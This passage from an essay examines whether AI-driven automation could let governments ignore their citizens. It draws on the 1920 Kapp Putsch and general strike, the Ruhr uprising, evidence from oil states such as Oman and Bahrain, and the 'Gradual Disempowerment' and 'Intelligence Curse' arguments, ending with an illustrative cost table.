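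So far robots have brought less production home than this suggests. Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States in 2016 and 2017, then closed both within a few years and moved some of the technology to suppliers in Asia. The economists Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers found that a 10 percent increase in robots per worker in rich countries went with a 6 percent increase in imports from poorer ones, apparently because more productive factories grew and bought more parts. But Marius Faber found that robots in the United States reduced Mexican exports and employment. The effect seems to depend on whether the robots do the foreign supplier's work or the steps before or after it. General-purpose robots would do both, so the rise in imports may not last.

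Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* extends the worry to every country without its own leading AI. It warns that these countries could lose their economic and political leverage, but allows that the real world may be more complicated. A loss of leverage has mixed effects on war between states. Rich countries would lose less by cutting off a poor one or by letting its neighbours attack it. But if nobody needed Bangladesh's garment workers, an invader would have little to gain there either. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, is more exposed to invasion. According to United Nations experts, Rwanda supports rebels who have seized coltan mines in the east of the country, where people still dig the ore by hand. Machines that could replace those miners would make such places more valuable to hold.

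## Internal conflict when a state needs fewer people

On 13 March 1920 about 5,000 soldiers marched into Berlin and drove out Germany's elected government without a fight. Their leaders gave up less than five days later, largely because workers and officials had refused to cooperate. A ruler with machines to do their work could ignore such a refusal, and some writers fear that ordinary people would then have little to bargain with.

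### The Kapp Putsch

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men, so the government ordered the Freikorps, volunteer units of former soldiers, to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz sent one of these units, the Ehrhardt Brigade, to Berlin instead. Army commanders there would not fire on fellow soldiers, so the president and most of the cabinet fled. Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official from East Prussia, declared himself chancellor.

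The Social Democrats in the government and the main unions called a general strike the same day, and by Monday 15 March it had spread across the country. Schneider (2021), in *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920*, puts the number of strikers at 12 million, about a fifth of the population. Trains and trams stopped, newspapers did not appear, and Berlin lost gas, electricity and water.

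Officials made it just as hard for Kapp to govern. At the press office, nobody could find a typist or a typewriter for his first proclamation, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. Officials at the Reichsbank, the central bank, would not sign the forms to release money for the soldiers' pay. Kapp's government told its representatives to take the money by force, but they refused.

Kapp offered the unions seats in his government, and when they declined, he threatened strike leaders and pickets with death. Soldiers shot at strikers in several cities. But a battalion in Berlin mutinied on the night of 16 March. The next morning the city's security police demanded Kapp's resignation, and the coup was over by evening.

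The historian Johannes Erger argued that the officials defeated the coup and that the strike alone would have been too weak. German History in Documents and Images' *The Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch* credits both. Their effects are hard to separate because many officials were also on strike. Whether officials or strikers stopped the coup would matter more today, because AI has advanced furthest in the kind of work the officials did. A computerised bank might have paid the soldiers as soon as someone entered the right password.

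There was no such strike when Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. About six million Germans were then out of work, so employers could easily have replaced strikers. Schneider also blames the split between Social Democrats and Communists and the weakness of the unions after years of crisis. Hitler, unlike Kapp, had taken office legally and had millions of supporters. The comparison suggests that a general strike is much harder to organise when employers need fewer workers, though it can't show how much unemployment mattered by itself.

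### The Ruhr uprising

Most strikers went back to work on 23 March, after the government promised to take account of the unions' demands, which included nationalising key industries and removing reactionaries from public office. In the Ruhr, workers had already taken up arms. Many were war veterans who wanted to finish the revolution of 1918. About 50,000 workers formed a "Red Ruhr Army", ten times as many men as had marched into Berlin, and soon controlled the region, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The “Red Ruhr Army” during a Roll Call in Dortmund (1920)*.

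The government feared for its survival and its coal supply. After talks failed, it sent in troops on 3 April, along with Freikorps, many of which had supported the coup a few weeks earlier. About 1,000 insurgents and 200 soldiers died in the fighting, and the troops shot many other insurgents after arresting them.

The workers' leverage contributed to this violence. Workers had seen during the strike how powerful they were, which encouraged some to demand more than the government would give. Their leverage was also temporary, which made the government's promises hard to trust, a problem that can also lead to war between states. Workers were much weaker once the strike was over, so the government had little reason to keep its word. Schneider finds that it broke most of its important promises, including those on nationalisation and punishing the coup's supporters. Anyone who expected this had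 a reason to keep fighting. Because the government needed coal, it had reason to bargain with the miners but also to retake the mines by force.

### The argument that AI would end this leverage

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people influence their governments both deliberately, for example by voting, and without trying, because the state depends on them, as in the consent argument. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second kind may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because no state has ever done without it.

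AI could make a state less dependent on its people without anyone planning it. A finance ministry might come to rely on taxes from AI companies, and a police force might buy software that does the work of a thousand analysts. Courts and parliaments might leave more of the law to AI systems until few people could follow it. Each step would save money or help a country keep up with its rivals. Elections could continue, but the government would lose less by ignoring what people wanted. Kulveit and colleagues think people might still be comfortable at this stage, with less crime and better public services. In their worst case, people cannot get even basic necessities.

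Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares this future with oil states. They argue that governments and companies look after people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. Oil weakens the financial reason, since a government that sells oil gains little by educating future taxpayers. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because an oil state still needs people in its army and offices, and its leaders know that the oil may run out.

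Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies and their customers grew to shares like these, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. But by their own figures, the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, about the same share as Norway gets from oil. Since Norway is among the richest countries in the world and the Congo is among the poorest, the share of revenue can't be a reliable warning.

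### Machines in place of police and soldiers

Suppose AI does most jobs and people ask the state for an income to replace their wages. A strike would do little harm, so the state could refuse. If people then protested or rebelled, the state would need police or soldiers to stop them, and human police and soldiers can disobey.

Several dictatorships have ended after soldiers or police refused orders, or after officials doubted that they would obey. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, where thousands of police and soldiers were waiting. The crowd was far larger than local officials had expected and they had no clear orders from Berlin, so they let the march go ahead. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or win independence. About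 53 percent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones, and nonviolent campaigns did much better when soldiers or police changed sides.

Kulveit and colleagues add that a government cannot harm the groups its police come from too much. Rulers have long got around this by hiring outsiders. Bahrain's monarchy, which gets most of its revenue from oil and gas, recruits many of its police from Pakistan and other countries. In early 2011 more than 100,000 people, out of fewer than 600,000 citizens, joined protests for democratic reform, and the unions called general strikes. But most private-sector workers were foreigners, so citizens could not stop the economy as the Germans had in 1920. The police did not change sides, and about 1,000 Saudi soldiers arrived to support the monarchy. The government cleared the protesters' camp, several dozen people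 died, and employers fired thousands who had taken part. Bahrain's monarchy can nearly do without its citizens' work and service, although it also had help from a powerful neighbour.

AI can already do much of a police state's surveillance, though machines cannot yet replace police officers on the street. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and nearly twice as many informers in a country of 16 million. The Carnegie Endowment counted at least 75 of 176 countries using AI for surveillance by 2019, according to the forum post *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*. Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition software after protests, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

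Automated forces would also change who could seize power. Kapp failed because he could not get enough clerks, railwaymen and soldiers to obey him. A general who controlled an army of machines might need only a few technicians. Kulveit and colleagues point out that government-controlled AI systems would not build factions of their own, which would protect rulers from some kinds of coup. But if only a few people held that control, a plotter would have fewer people to win over.

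Rebels might get such machines too. In *Tearing at the Seams*, a review of research on automation and democracy, von Knebel (2026) writes that autonomous weapons could spread so widely that governments would again have to fear revolt and make concessions. This would be a dangerous way to keep governments responsive, because the same weapons would help anyone else who wanted to start a war.

### Oil states and their citizens

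In *The Oil Curse* (2012), the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil states were 50 percent more likely than other countries to have authoritarian rulers and more than twice as likely to have civil wars. Such comparisons can mislead, because many of these countries were authoritarian before they found oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that oil began to hinder democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took over the oil industry from foreign companies and kept far more of the profits. If they are right, AI profits would free a government from depending on its citizens only if the government could collect those profits.

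The evidence on repression supports Drago and Laine's worry. Jacqueline DeMeritt and Joseph Young found that governments that relied more on oil and gas were more likely to torture, imprison or kill their opponents. The evidence on civil war is weaker. Anca Cotet and Kevin Tsui found that the link between oil and civil war disappears when researchers compare each country with itself over time. Matthias Basedau and Jann Lay found more civil war in countries that depended heavily on oil, but little in those with the most oil per person. Countries with that much oil per person, such as Qatar, can afford both generous benefits and strong security forces. A fully automated economy might produce far more per person than any oilfield, so this evidence suggests that a state with such an economy could avoid civil war and still repress its people.

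Peace of this kind can still involve great suffering. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, when rulers who would stay in power for decades took over. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's fell only from 263 to 109. If Equatorial Guinea had perhaps 30,000 births in 2010, about 3,000 more children died there that year than would have died at Oman's rate. That is more than twice the number killed in the fighting in the Ruhr in 1920, but a count of deaths in armed conflict would include none of them.

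Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats the rulers faced. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970 during a serious rebellion in the south and used public services to win people over. Saudi Arabia similarly announced about $130 billion of extra spending in 2011, as uprisings spread through the region. Both governments feared a revolt, so they gave benefits even to people who could not have ruined them by striking. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government whose AI could detect nearly every plot and whose drones could defeat an uprising.

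Norway shows that oil need not have these effects. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it has saved much of the income in a public fund worth over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, but Norway has never had to do without its people's work. Most Norwegian adults have jobs, and the state still gets about 70 percent of its revenue from sources other than oil.

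### Votes, ownership and shared income

Political rights can survive after a government stops needing the people who hold them. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and nobody lost the vote as a result. Pensioners are stronger evidence, since few of them work or fight, yet rich countries spend around 8 percent of GDP on public pensions and politicians find these very hard to cut. But pensioners have working relatives, and younger voters expect to grow old, so people who aren't needed at any age might get less sympathy.

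Drago and Laine accept that institutions change slowly but expect incentives to change them eventually. One of their examples is the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was so scarce that a small elite could dominate the battlefield, whereas iron could equip large armies of ordinary men, and inequality fell. Such changes took generations, so the example is a poor guide to how quickly a modern democracy would weaken, and voters might have time to protect themselves.

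One way would be to share the income from AI. If output per person tripled, giving everyone half of today's average income would take only a sixth of total output. Drago and Laine worry that a country that taxed AI companies to pay for this would fall behind its rivals. Many countries could probably afford a sixth, though a government in a close arms race might still prefer to buy more computers.

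Kulveit and colleagues raise a more serious problem. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an allowance, people depend on the state for their income but the state no longer needs them, so it could stop paying anyone who protested. Shares in AI companies would be somewhat safer than an allowance because a government would have to confiscate them openly, though a government that ignored the courts could still do so.

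The owners of AI companies might also restrain rulers, since the government would need their taxes, but they would not necessarily defend everyone else. Von Knebel describes Carles Boix's argument that owners accept democracy more readily when they can move their wealth abroad, because voters then cannot tax them too heavily. Software is easy to move, but data centres and power stations are not, so their owners might fear voters as much as oilfield owners do.

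### Did armies and factories produce democracy?

The fear that automation will end democracy rests partly on the idea that governments gave people rights because they needed soldiers and workers. The concessions governments made during the two world wars are only mixed evidence for this idea.

Von Knebel finds more support for the influence of mass armies and educated workforces than for the idea that rulers shared power because they feared an armed population. Countries where people own many guns are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. The review focuses on reforms that rulers led and mostly leaves out revolutions, so it probably understates the importance of fear. Gun ownership is also a poor measure of the power to resist, since most of the strikers who defeated Kapp were unarmed.

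The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that governments in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden extended the vote to prevent unrest. In their theory, the vote solves the problem with promises that the Ruhr workers faced, because a government can take back a wage rise once a strike is over but cannot easily take back the vote. If this is right, people who lose their leverage may keep some of what it won them, though they would still have trouble defending it against another coup like Kapp's.

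### Which change comes first

The danger depends on whether a government stops needing workers or soldiers first. Suppose a government takes in 100 a year and its people demand support that would cost 25. If it refuses, it loses revenue to strikes, pays for more policing and risks a revolt that would cost it a year's revenue. The chance of revolt is 10 percent if its soldiers are human and 1 percent if they are machines.

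| The government needs | Lost to strikes | Policing | Expected loss from revolt | Total cost of refusing | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers and soldiers | 30 | 5 | 10 | 45 | Agree |
| Soldiers only | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Refuse |
| Workers only | 30 | 2 | 1 | 33 | Agree |
| Neither | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 | Refuse |

The numbers are invented, but they show why open conflict is most likely when a government needs soldiers but not workers. In the example, that government refuses the demand even though the chance of revolt is still one in ten. Its soldiers may change sides because they have friends and relatives who have lost their jobs. Unemployed men would also be cheap to recruit, as in Colombia, for both the army and rebels.

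A government that needs workers but not soldiers has more reason to agree. However, it could also use its machines to force people to work, a possibility the table leaves out. If it needs neither workers nor soldiers, it can refuse with little risk, and there may be hardly any fighting however badly people live.

For now, automation seems to be leading towards governments that need soldiers more than workers, because AI is replacing office work first and drones still need large crews. This change will take some time to complete, because lorry drivers or power engineers could still stop a modern city by striking. People who want lasting protection, such as shares in AI companies or a law that only human officers may use force against a crowd, are more likely to get it while they can still strike.
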